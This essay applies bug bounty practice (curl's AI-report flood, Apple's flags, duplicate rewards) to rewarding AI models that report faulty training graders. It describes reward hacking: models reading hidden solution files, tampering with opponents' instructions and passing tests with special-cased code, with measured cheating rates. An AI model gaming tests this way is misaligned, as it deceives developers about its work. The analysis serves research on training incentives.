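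Apple sets its awards by how far an attack gets, whatever route it takes. An attack that starts from a malicious web page earns up to $10,000 for running code inside the browser's web process, up to $300,000 for escaping the sandbox around that process, and up to $1 million for reaching the kernel. Where a flag applies, it shows both sides which of these the researcher achieved. She therefore has a good idea of the award before she submits, which partly offsets the disadvantage of having to disclose the flaw before the company names a sum. She also gets paid sooner. Apple used to wait until it had fixed the flaw, which could take months, but it now processes a report with a flag as soon as an engineer has confirmed it. Apple will also read a report with a flag from someone it has suspended for repeatedly sending invalid reports.

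Flags cover only some of the flaws Apple pays for. A report of a lock screen bypass, for instance, must include a video, and reports in areas without flags must include a written analysis that someone has to read and judge.

### Proof that a grader is wrong

Something like a Target Flag would suit a common grader fault, where the model can read files it shouldn't see. The developer could put a random string in the file of hidden tests. A model reporting the leak would quote the string, and a simple comparison would confirm that it had reached the file.

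In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a similar mechanism to measure reward hacking. They had models play text-based games with access to a simulated file system containing planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file with the solution. Software recorded whenever a model took one. Averaged across 12 models, cheating rates ranged from 3.8% of runs for tampering with an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug in the game's code.

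Their detector counts any reading of the solution file as a hack. That's reasonable for a measurement, but a bounty can't use the same rule, because it would treat a model that opens the file, sees what it is and reports it the same as one that copies the answer. The developer has to score what the model does after it opens the file.

A planted string doesn't help with the prime task, where a hidden test wrongly requires `is_prime(7)` to return False. A model can prove this flaw by submitting a solution that meets the specification but fails the tests, such as the correct function. It can also submit one that violates the specification but passes the tests, such as the function with the extra line for 7.

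In both cases the developer can run the tests automatically to confirm whether the solution passes. Deciding whether it meets the specification is harder, because the developer normally relies on the grader for that and the grader is now in dispute. The model can make this easier by naming one input on which the test and the specification conflict. In the prime task that input is 7, so the triager has to check one value instead of a whole program.

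Checking a single value doesn't settle every real dispute. One SWE-bench task has tests that expect the name `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions. The dispute is whether a competent programmer should have guessed the name from the surrounding code. Someone still has to judge that, but a failing solution at least shows exactly what the disagreement is about.

When a model could prove a flaw with either a correct solution that fails or a wrong solution that passes, I think the developer should ask for the correct solution. A wrong solution that passes is an exploit, so a developer who demands one is training the model to write exploits. Sometimes an exploit is the only possible proof, because the tests are too lenient and no correct solution fails them. The model should then submit the exploit as an attachment that the grader doesn't score, because otherwise it could collect both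 the reporting reward and full marks.

### Severity, and where a flaw begins

A flaw's severity rating depends on both how easy it is to exploit and how much damage an attack would do, and a very damaging flaw can be hard to exploit. In 2026 the curl project fixed a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, which is among the worst outcomes an attack can have. But the upload had to be about 135 kilobytes, the attack code had to fit into about 23 bytes, and the computer had to allocate memory in a particular pattern that varies from system to system. An attempted attack would most likely just crash curl. The project therefore rated the flaw HIGH, though a reasonable person could have rated it CRITICAL.

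Reporters tend to overstate the severity of their findings. Money is the obvious reason, and a critical vulnerability also looks better on a CV. But a reporter can also overstate severity in good faith, because she knows what she made the software do but may not know how people use it. Stenberg complains of AI-assisted reports that rely on combinations of options no real application is likely to use. He also says researchers almost never understate a problem, and curl now relies on this. Since 26 October 2026 the project has told researchers to post LOW or MEDIUM severity flaws in public, where attackers can also read them. This would be much riskier if researchers often mistook serious flaws for minor ones.

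Ten days later, curl received findings from OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic that checks important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The scanner had labelled 45 findings as vulnerabilities, one of them MEDIUM and the rest LOW, and had separately listed another 23 as ordinary bugs. Curl's maintainers assessed the 45 and confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of them LOW. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

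On these figures, 11% of the findings were valid if "valid" means a confirmed vulnerability, but 41 of the 45 (91%) described a real fault. Most of the errors were real faults wrongly labelled as vulnerabilities. The label matters to curl because each confirmed vulnerability needs a public identifier and an advisory, and everyone who distributes curl then has to respond.

The confirmed rate also depends on the project's threshold for a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its threshold for a LOW vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. That makes the 11% hard to compare with the 15–16% that Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, gave for all of curl's incoming reports in the spring. Still, the scanner seems to label findings as vulnerabilities too readily, and other AI tools do too. In May 2026, as SecurityWeek reported, an analysis of curl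 with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, upheld one. Curl had ended its bounty by then, so money can't explain the labels in either case.

Graders need a line like this even more than curl does, because every finite set of tests accepts some wrong program. Suppose the developer has corrected the test for 7, and the tests now check only 4, 5, 7 and 8. A function that calls every odd number prime will pass, although it's wrong about 9. A programmer could easily make that mistake, so the tests are too weak and a report of it deserves payment. But even if the developer adds a thousand more numbers, a function that stores the right answer for every tested number and returns False for all others will still pass. A developer who pays for any wrong program that passes will therefore be paying for reports on every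 task in the collection.

One workable rule is to reward a report only if the wrong program contains a mistake that someone might make without having seen the tests. A program that just stores the answers would then get no reward as evidence of weak tests. If the model could store the answers only because the environment had leaked the tests, the leak is the flaw it should report.

Minor flaws are awkward to reward. Apple pays $1,000 for reports of low-impact issues that it decides to fix anyway, partly because they often come from newcomers it wants to encourage. With a model, a small reward can discourage reporting. If the average attempt at a task earns 0.4, an attempt that earns 0.2 for pointing out a trivial gap is below average, and training makes that behaviour rarer. A reward above the average would avoid this but produce a great many trivial reports. Losing those reports is probably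 better, as long as the model has some unscored place to mention small faults.

The developer should also decide how severe each flaw is. If it gives larger rewards for flaws that the model calls severe, training will teach the model to call every flaw severe. The developer can instead measure how much the flaw changes scores. The test for 7 lowers the score of every correct function from 1 to 0, which is as severe as a grading error can be on that task.

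### Paying only the first reporter

In April 2014 Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw, later known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The flaw had been there for years, but they found it within days of each other. An ordinary bounty program would have paid only for the earlier report.

Companies have sensible reasons to pay only for the first report of a flaw. A second report adds little, and paying for duplicates would invite researchers to share their findings with friends and collect several times. But the rule also encourages researchers to submit as soon as they suspect something, before they have worked out what it is, and whoever reports second gets no money for their work.

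Apple discourages rushed reports by paying for the first complete and actionable report, even if a less complete one arrived earlier. A researcher who has proved one part of an exploit chain can still submit that part immediately. If she then submits the full chain before Apple releases the fix, Apple reconsiders the award.

How much this matters depends on how often two people find the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicates among the more serious vulnerabilities in the records of four software projects. It treated a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. Google's own automated testing could be one of the parties, but repeat reports from the same source didn't count.

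| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that an earlier version of the research put the rate at 15% to 20%. Herr and colleagues lowered it after finding that some of Chrome's duplicates came from one automated system reporting the same flaw twice. The revised figures are probably too low, because people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public, and some projects keep poor records. For example, OpenSSL's two duplicates don't include Heartbleed, because the project credited only Mehta.

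Ablon and Bogart got a much lower figure by a different method. They obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a private company had collected between 2002 and 2016, and measured what share of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The share was 5.76% in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years.

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could see a second discovery only if it became public, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out, so they would have missed a spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could see private reports to the vendor. The flaws probably differed as well. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different techniques from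 those who report to vendors. Many people run the same automated testing tools on Chrome, so they tend to find the same flaws.

The higher figures are the relevant ones for a bounty program, and they allow a rough estimate of the pressure on researchers to report quickly. In the Android data, someone else had reported 13.9% of the vulnerabilities within a month of the first report. Suppose a researcher who faces the same odds has found an Android flaw and could spend a month building an exploit before reporting it. If she waits, she keeps 86.1% of her chance of being first, so the exploit has to raise her award by at least 16% to be worth the delay. That's a modest premium, and Apple pays five times as much for a report with its permission database flag as for the same kind of report without it. But at a 50% risk of a duplicate, the exploit would have to double the award. AI is raising the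 risk of duplicates, since researchers with similar models find similar flaws. Stenberg says curl now gets very detailed duplicates, which he thinks wouldn't happen if people were writing the reports themselves.

Programs can reduce duplicate reports by bringing in new researchers. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao, Grossklags and Chuang (2017) measured the diminishing returns to researchers who stay with one program on HackerOne. They concluded that a program gains more by attracting new researchers than by getting more work out of the ones it has. This is probably because each person has particular skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can find.

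### Sixteen reports of one flaw

Duplicate reports are the norm in training. Training often compares several attempts by the same model at the same task, so if the model notices in one attempt that the test for 7 is wrong, it will probably notice in others too.

Suppose all 16 attempts in a group report the flaw with the same evidence, and the reporting reward is 1.5. If the developer rewards only the first report, the average reward is about 0.09. Training then reinforces the first report by 1.41 and discourages each of the other fifteen by 0.09. These effects cancel, so training doesn't reinforce reporting itself. Instead, the model learns from any accidental difference between the first report and the rest. If "first" means the attempt that finished soonest, that difference is speed, and training encourages the same haste as human bounty programs.

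If the developer rewards all 16 attempts equally, each scores the average of 1.5, so the model learns nothing from this group either. This does little harm because the model is already doing what the developer wants, but it wastes computing time.

The choice matters more while reports are still a minority. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts report the flaw, 10 exploit it for a score of 1, and 2 submit the correct function for a score of 0. Assume for simplicity that the developer accepts all the reports and catches none of the exploits. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group average.

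| Behaviour | Attempts | Every report paid | Only the first report paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 4 | +0.50 | +0.78 for the first, −0.72 for the other three |
| Exploit the flaw | 10 | 0.00 | +0.28 |
| Submit the correct function | 2 | −1.00 | −0.72 |

If every report earns the reward, training favours reporting. If only the first report earns it, the four reports together get a push of about −1.4, and training favours the exploit. Splitting the 1.5 among the four reporters would give the same total. Whether the reward goes to the first reporter or is split, the bounty weakens as reporting becomes more common, because each new reporter lowers what the others can expect. Two reporters in a group average 0.75 each, which is less than the reward for an exploit. If every attempt either reported or exploited, reporting would stop growing at about 6 attempts in 100.

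The developer should reward every accepted report, whatever the other attempts in the group did. The rewards are numbers rather than money, so giving 16 of them doesn't use up a budget as paying 16 bounties would. The developer's engineers won't have to read the same report 16 times, because software can merge duplicates after scoring and before anyone reads them. Once the engineers have repaired the test, a report that it's wrong is false and gets no reward.

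Rewards should differ only because the reports differ. If 12 of the 16 name the input 7 and show that it's prime, while 4 only assert that the tests are broken, the developer can give the 12 a reward of 1.5 and the 4 nothing. The average is then 1.125, so training reinforces the good reports by 0.375 and penalizes the bare assertions by 1.125. The model can then learn to supply evidence even from a group in which every attempt complains about the grader.

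Equal rewards have a drawback. If a task has an obvious flaw and a subtle one, the model can earn the full reward by reporting the obvious one every time. The developer could add a bonus for flaws that few other attempts found, but this would also reward far-fetched complaints, like those curl gets about strange combinations of options. Following Maillart and his colleagues, the developer would do better to add a different model. Sixteen attempts by one model resemble one researcher trying sixteen times, and a second model may notice flaws that the first never would.

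## What happened at curl when reports became cheap to write

Rules about proof, severity and duplicates help only if someone has time to apply them. Curl's maintainers, who confirmed five of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, have run short of time twice since AI made reports easy to write. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, and the project decided to stop paying for reports. In 2026 most reports describe a real fault of some kind, and the maintainers have more work than ever. Stenberg complained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that many people still think curl suffers from made-up reports, though these had practically disappeared by the spring. After they disappeared, he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had become concerned about the hours he was working.

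### False reports that looked real

Curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund through which software companies pay for reports of flaws in open-source projects. Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the project had received 415 reports by January 2024. The maintainers had confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 77 (19%) were mostly reports of ordinary bugs, and the remaining 274 described neither.

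Two thirds of the reports were therefore useless, but they didn't trouble Stenberg much because he could usually dismiss them quickly. Typically, someone had searched the source code for suspicious patterns and sent in the results without further analysis. He compared these reports to the more stupid kind of spam.

AI-written reports took longer to dismiss. On 28 December 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold, and attackers can sometimes use one to run their own code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and its author had a decent reputation on HackerOne.

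Stenberg read the code, found nothing wrong, and read it twice more. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, he asked where exactly the overflow happened. The reporter answered this and later questions with more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He suspected a language model had written the answers but couldn't be sure. Curl's bounty didn't cover WebSocket, which was still experimental, so the report could not have earned anything.

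A false report is even harder to refute when it is vague. In 2025 curl received one about a supposed flaw in how it handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. Security researcher Harry Sintonen observed that the report looked convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert, but was vague about how to reproduce the problem. A triager who fails to reproduce such a flaw can't tell whether the flaw is absent or she tried the wrong steps. Sintonen also thought some projects were paying for reports like this. If so, a person could make money by sending such reports to many programs, even though curl always refused to pay.

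In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated how much time the reports took. Curl's security team had seven members, and each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

### The end of the bounty

In May 2025, Stenberg compared the reports to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests (Purdy, 2025, *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities*). In the same statement, he said that curl had yet to see one valid security report made with AI help (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

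By July the maintainers had recognised about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written material, and confirmed about 5% as vulnerabilities. Excluding the slop raises the confirmed rate only to about 6% (5 in 80), still far below the old 15%, so the remaining reports had become worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who wrote those reports, and that they had hidden its use better. He also wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years.

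The pace continued into the new year, with seven AI-generated submissions in one 16-hour period, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Stenberg reported in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that in almost seven years the program had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. He was proud of the program and expected the best researchers to keep reporting without payment. He hoped the others would lose their reason for "submitting made up lies".

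### What came next

The project left HackerOne at the same time and took reports through GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Over the next few weeks it received substantially fewer reports. Stenberg didn't know whether this was because curl had stopped paying for them or because some of the people sending slop hadn't found the new form yet. GitHub turned out to be a poor fit. For example, it emailed the full text of confidential reports to the team and gave the maintainers no way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

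The number of reports rose again, but the slop did not return. By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg put the share that were confirmed at 15–16%, slightly higher than before the slop began. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

The reports had improved more than the confirmed rate suggests. Stenberg says about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug. Almost 60% described either an ordinary bug or a confirmed vulnerability, compared with 34% in the bounty's first years.

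In May curl was getting more than one report a day. Halfway through the release cycle, the maintainers had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next version, a project record. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and he feared the backlog would only grow if the team fell behind.

So the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August, a break that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with paid support contracts could still get help. He pointed out that anyone worried about an emergency could buy a contract, but nobody did. One report reached his private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers spent the month reviewing neglected contributions and fixing documentation, and they enjoyed it enough that he expects to do it again.

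The break did not reduce the number of undiscovered flaws. Curl's release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the HIGH-severity flaw in file uploads. An Anthropic employee had found that flaw with OSS Scanner and reported it in September, with no bounty on offer. It was curl's first flaw of that severity in three years.

Later that month the project stopped handling LOW and MEDIUM flaws in private. More than 90% of recent submissions had clearly been below HIGH, so the change makes nearly all the work public. Stenberg doesn't expect public reports to take any less work, but he hopes more people will share it. The team had considered ignoring LOW flaws altogether, but a flaw that curl ignored could still get a vulnerability identifier, because anyone can appeal to the body that oversees them.

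By 18 November the maintainers still hadn't fixed 11 of the faults OSS Scanner had found. Curl had asked to join the service, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider if the findings stay so minor.

### The arithmetic of triage

The maintainers read about 7 reports for each vulnerability they confirm when the confirmed rate is 15%, and 20 when it is 5%. The return to 15% therefore brought the work per confirmed vulnerability back to its old level, but the maintainers' total work depends on how many reports arrive.

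Stenberg's figures allow a rough estimate of triage time. He said in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. That suggests about 365 reports a year at the current rate, compared with 180 in 2025 and 80 in 2024. The estimate assumes that each report takes two hours to triage, equivalent to four people spending half an hour each, which is near the bottom of his range.

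| | Reports a year | Confirmed rate | Reports read per confirmed vulnerability | Confirmed vulnerabilities a year | Triage hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 | 15% | 6.7 | 12 | 160 |
| 2025 | 180 | 5% | 20 | 9 | 360 |
| 2026, at the rate in May | 365 | 15% | 6.7 | 55 | 730 |

The estimates fit the totals Stenberg published. The count of confirmed vulnerabilities rose by 23 between January 2024 and January 2026, compared with 21 in the table. In May he projected at least 60 for all of 2026.

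Triage took twice as many hours in 2026 as in 2025, even though the hours per confirmed vulnerability fell from 40 to about 13. A confirmed vulnerability also makes more work than a false report, because someone has to write a fix, work out which versions contain the flaw and publish an advisory. If that takes ten hours per vulnerability (an invented figure), the yearly total including triage is 280 hours in 2024, 450 in 2025 and 1,280 in 2026. A confirmed rate of 30% would raise the 2026 total to about 1,800 hours, because the team would have twice as many vulnerabilities to fix.

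Seven reports a week could exceed the capacity of a team like this. Suppose each report needs an hour from Stenberg and an hour each from three of his six colleagues. The seven reports would take 21 hours of the colleagues' time, but if each colleague has three hours a week for curl, they have only 18 hours in total.

The reports still make curl's users safer, because curl is fixing reported vulnerabilities at about six times its 2025 rate. A company could hire more people to triage the reports, but curl depends on volunteers and a few people whose work its support customers pay for, so too many good reports can overwhelm it just as too many bad ones did.

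### Money or tools

Stenberg suspected that payment was a large part of the reason for the 2025 flood. Suppose it takes an effort worth *c* to send an unchecked report, that the report has a chance *p* of earning a bounty, and that the bounty is *B*. Someone who cares only about money will send it if

*p* × *B* > *c*

Curl paid an average of about $1,150 per bounty. If 1 in 100 unchecked reports succeeded, a rate made up for illustration, each would earn $11.50 on average. Few people would spend an afternoon composing a fake vulnerability for that, but a chatbot cuts the work to a few minutes, which makes the bounty worth pursuing. On this account, the flood of reports required both the bounties and an easy way to write reports, which would explain why curl could pay bounties for five years without a flood.

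But other programs offered both and weren't flooded. HackerOne compared curl's report volume over the year before its bounty ended with that of other open-source projects that paid, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Curl's volume rose sharply, while theirs mostly stayed flat or fell slightly. Node.js is an especially close comparison because its rewards, like curl's, came from the Internet Bug Bounty through HackerOne, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* found in 2025 that Mozilla and the bounty platform Bugcrowd hadn't seen a large increase in bad reports either.

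Stenberg doesn't know why curl fared worse than the other projects. It is very famous and its code is public, but the other projects' code is public too. It is also written in C, where buffer overflows are a classic mistake, and 6 of the 21 false reports he listed in July 2025 have a buffer overflow in the title. But Ruby's main interpreter is also written largely in C. Some of the other projects may have had more trouble later. Before its bounty stopped, Node.js started requiring reporters to have a minimum reputation score on HackerOne.

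The evidence from after January 2026 is clearer about volume than about quality. Reports to curl doubled when nobody was paying for them, so payment can't explain the high volume. People had other reasons to report, such as getting credit for a published vulnerability or, for a company that sells AI tools, showing that its product works.

The improvement in quality is harder to explain, because two things changed at nearly the same time. Ending payment may have driven away people who sent unchecked reports, but the tools were also getting better, and Stenberg mostly credits the tools in his posts. Curl received its first accurate AI-assisted report in August 2025, from a Google team called Big Sleep. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible faults he had found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from it.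 Rogers and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle eventually reported over 400 possible faults between them, and few were completely wrong.

AI could find real flaws in curl five months before the bounty ended, yet the false reports kept coming. This doesn't show that money was the explanation, because those flaws were found by experts using specialist tools, while the people sending slop were probably using ordinary chatbots. By May 2026 Stenberg thought all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws, and such models would have improved the work of careless reporters too.

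Evidence from other projects supports the tools as the explanation for the better reports. In April Stenberg asked on social media whether other maintainers were seeing more and better reports, and people from 27 projects said they were. One was Firefox, whose developer has paid bounties since 2004. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed the trend were presumably more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision about its own bounty can't explain an improvement in so many projects at once.

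### Google's pause

False reports remained a problem elsewhere despite better tools. On 1 October 2026, Google's bug bounty program for its open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the code itself. Google blamed a large rise in automated submissions and said, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that "the vast majority" of them were not valid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

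The pause is partial. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (2026), the program still takes supply chain reports, Google may accept some product flaws through its Cloud program, and reports from before October are unaffected. In the same month, Google quadrupled the base reward for memory bugs in Chrome, so it evidently hasn't concluded that paying for reports is a mistake in general.

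Google had tried for months to keep the program open. In March it began to demand stronger proof for some kinds of report, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). It complained at the time that many AI-generated reports invented ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) notes the irony that Google spent much of the year praising AI as a bug finder.

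Comparing Google with curl is weak evidence that paid programs get slop and unpaid ones don't, because Google hasn't published figures and "not valid" could mean several things. About 85% of the reports curl receives aren't confirmed vulnerabilities either, and a company that counted ordinary bugs as invalid might describe curl's reports the same way. The complaint about invented flaws is better evidence of a real difference, since curl now gets hardly any.

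Evidence from the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne, where most programs pay, is mixed. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* said that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026 and that most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. That same month, curl reopened on HackerOne without payment and found the slop gone. But HackerOne said its submissions rose 76% in the year to March while the valid share held steady at 25%, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*.

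Payment alone can't explain the flood, because similar paid programs had no such flood in 2025 and curl's volume doubled without payment. Nor can better tools alone have ended false reports, since Google and Bugcrowd were still getting them in 2026. Most plausibly, AI made all reports easier to produce, and as it improved it produced more true ones. Payment probably adds to the number of people who send AI output without checking it, though the size of this effect seems to vary a lot between programs. Curl could test this by restoring the bounty for a few months and seeing whether the slop came back, but people there are unlikely to want to.

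### Other programs that stopped paying

Several other programs have closed or paused since curl's did. Their stated reasons differ, though news reports tend to group them together and blame AI slop.

| Program | Stopped | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curl | 31 January 2026 | All payments | Too many bad reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | 27 March 2026 | New submissions | Findings outpacing the capacity to fix them |
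| Node.js | After the Internet Bug Bounty's pause | All payments | Loss of funding |
| Intel | September 2026 | All payments | None given |
| Google, open-source software | 1 October 2026 | Reports of product vulnerabilities | Mostly invalid automated submissions |

The Internet Bug Bounty had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of payouts going to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* relays HackerOne's view that AI-assisted research had upset this balance. The fund's problem was therefore closer to curl's in May, when curl was getting too many good reports, than to curl's in January. In September the fund was still paying $68 to $2,257 each for reports already in the queue.

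That fund also paid curl's bounties, so curl would probably have lost its bounty money two months later even if it had kept the program open. It would also have needed more money, because 55 vulnerabilities a year at $1,150 each would cost about $63,000, more than half of what the program had spent in almost seven years.

Intel's case shows that outsiders can infer little from the closure of a bounty program. Intel used to pay up to $100,000 for a flaw in its hardware or software, and it credited the bounty with 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities it addressed in 2020. In September 2026 it replaced the program with one that pays nothing. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program*, which broke the news, suggested that AI-written reports might have contributed. Later articles repeated this guess, which Intel hasn't confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that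 paid up to $100,000 per flaw* reported that AMD's program was also marked as suspended, but the platform that hosts it can suspend programs automatically, so AMD may not have decided to suspend it.

### When the developer falls behind

A developer who rewards flaw reports could face both of curl's problems in one training run, with false reports at first and too many true ones later. The engineers who worked on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* needed about 50 minutes for each task the team repaired or discarded. At that pace, handling 1,000 distinct flaw reports would take more than 800 hours, far longer than a model needs to write them.

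Curl's remedies mostly don't transfer to AI systems that report flawed graders. Curl could stop paying for reports because people had other reasons to submit them, but if a model's flaw reports score 0, training makes them rarer.

Curl could also stop reading reports for a month, and reporters could wait until August. Training can't ignore a report so easily, because the algorithm needs a score for every attempt it learns from. Scoring unread reports 0 would have the same effect as not paying. If they all earn the reward, training favours whatever kind of report is easiest to write. The developer could hold the attempts back until an engineer has judged the reports, but by then the model will have changed, and this kind of training works best with recent attempts.

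It would be better to leave unread reports out of the update, so that training neither encourages nor discourages them. If the engineers have time for only 100 of 1,000 reports, they can check 100 chosen at random and train on those. The model then gets less feedback about reporting, but the feedback isn't biased. Picking the reports that look quickest to check would teach the model to look for flaws that are quick to check, and subtle flaws would go unrewarded.

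Software can do some of the checking before an engineer sees a report. Curl already does this for code changes that outsiders propose. Other projects have complained of a flood of AI-written proposals, but in January Stenberg said that curl had no such problem, because about 200 automated checks run on each proposal and the maintainers needn't look at it until it passes. Automatic test runs could filter flaw reports in the same way, so that engineers need only look at those whose evidence the tests confirm.

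## Keeping invalid reports down without losing good ones

Most bounty programs neither pay nor charge for an invalid report, so a researcher who isn't sure of a finding can send it in for the program's staff to check instead of spending an afternoon checking it herself. Programs have tried many ways to discourage unchecked reports, but nearly all of these methods also turn away some people who find real flaws.

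### Why researchers leave the checking to the program

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled this decision. Their researcher divides her time between searching for possible flaws and checking the ones she has found. She throws out any finding that her checks show to be false and reports everything else, including whatever she hasn't checked. Her payoff is

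*b* × *g* × *D* − *W* × (*t* + *v*)

where *D* is the number of possible flaws she finds, *g* is the share of them that are real, *b* is the bounty, *t* is the time she spends searching, *v* is the time she spends checking, and *W* is the value of an hour of her time.

In this model, the researcher reports every real flaw whether or not she has checked it, so checking never earns her another bounty. She also isn't penalized for the false reports that checking would catch. Since checking takes time, she does best by not checking at all. The program would benefit if she checked, because it has to process every report she sends.

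Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only researchers whose share of valid reports is high enough. A rate threshold limits how many reports each researcher can send in a given period. A "validation reward", despite its name, deducts money from the researcher's earnings for each invalid report, and the program can raise its bounties to compensate. They tested the remedies on a hypothetical program where 20% of findings are real, a valid report is worth 10 and processing any report costs 1. The table shows how much each remedy, at its best setting, improved the program's net benefit.

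| Remedy | Everyone checks quickly | Some people check slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate threshold | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The program gains even though it loses some valid reports. On these numbers, it would get 20 valid and 80 invalid reports without a remedy, but about 15 valid and 5 invalid ones under the best accuracy threshold. Researchers search less because each finding now takes more work, but the program has a fifth as many reports to process.

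The deduction does best with a mixed group because each person can decide how much checking is worthwhile, while a threshold holds everyone to the same standard. With the bounty Laszka and colleagues used in the first comparison, a deduction of only about a twelfth of the bounty is enough to make the quick checkers check everything. The slow ones never find checking worthwhile at that bounty. They send fewer reports as the deduction grows, and stop taking part once it reaches about a fifth of the bounty. Laszka and colleagues warn that all three remedies can drive researchers away when bounties are low.

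The percentages come from invented inputs, so they are weak evidence about any real program. The ranking is more believable, especially the poor result for rate thresholds, because a threshold suppresses valid reports if it is slightly too low and does nothing if it is slightly too high.

### Scores and limits

HackerOne has used a version of the accuracy threshold for about ten years. According to its documentation, a researcher gains 7 reputation points for a report that the program accepts, loses 5 for one it closes as "not applicable", and loses 10 for spam. Reports closed as "informative" don't change her score. If all her reports are either accepted or not applicable, she gains points overall only when more than five in twelve are accepted.

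Programs can also require a minimum "signal", a score based on a researcher's last 365 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* gives the possible range as −1 to 7, with 0 as the usual setting, and warns that only a minority of active researchers score above 3. A researcher below a program's minimum gets three trial reports, shared among all the programs whose minimum she misses. One accepted report restores all three. If none is accepted, she has to wait 90 days.

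It's hard to tell how much these rules have achieved. Laszka and colleagues wrote that minimum scores and rate limits had together cut the share of invalid reports on HackerOne from 54% to around 25%. But their source, HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, says that earlier efforts had already cut the share by about half, to 28%, and presents minimum scores as a way to reduce the rest. Those earlier efforts included reputation points and a simpler rate limiter, so scores and limits may still account for much of the drop. The announcement also reports that 10% of researchers sent half of the remaining invalid reports. Restricting those few people could therefore remove many invalid reports, but it would also lose good ones if they send many of those too.

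Curl used HackerOne's reputation system, but Stenberg says that it and the other available settings weren't enough. Reputation requirements can't stop false reports from people with good records, such as the WebSocket report that took up Stenberg's afternoon in 2023. Node.js tightened its rules after receiving more than 30 reports in a month. Its *HackerOne Signal Requirement* sets the minimum Signal score at 1 and directs people below it to contact the security team on Slack. Someone with a poor record can therefore still report a serious finding, though it takes more effort.

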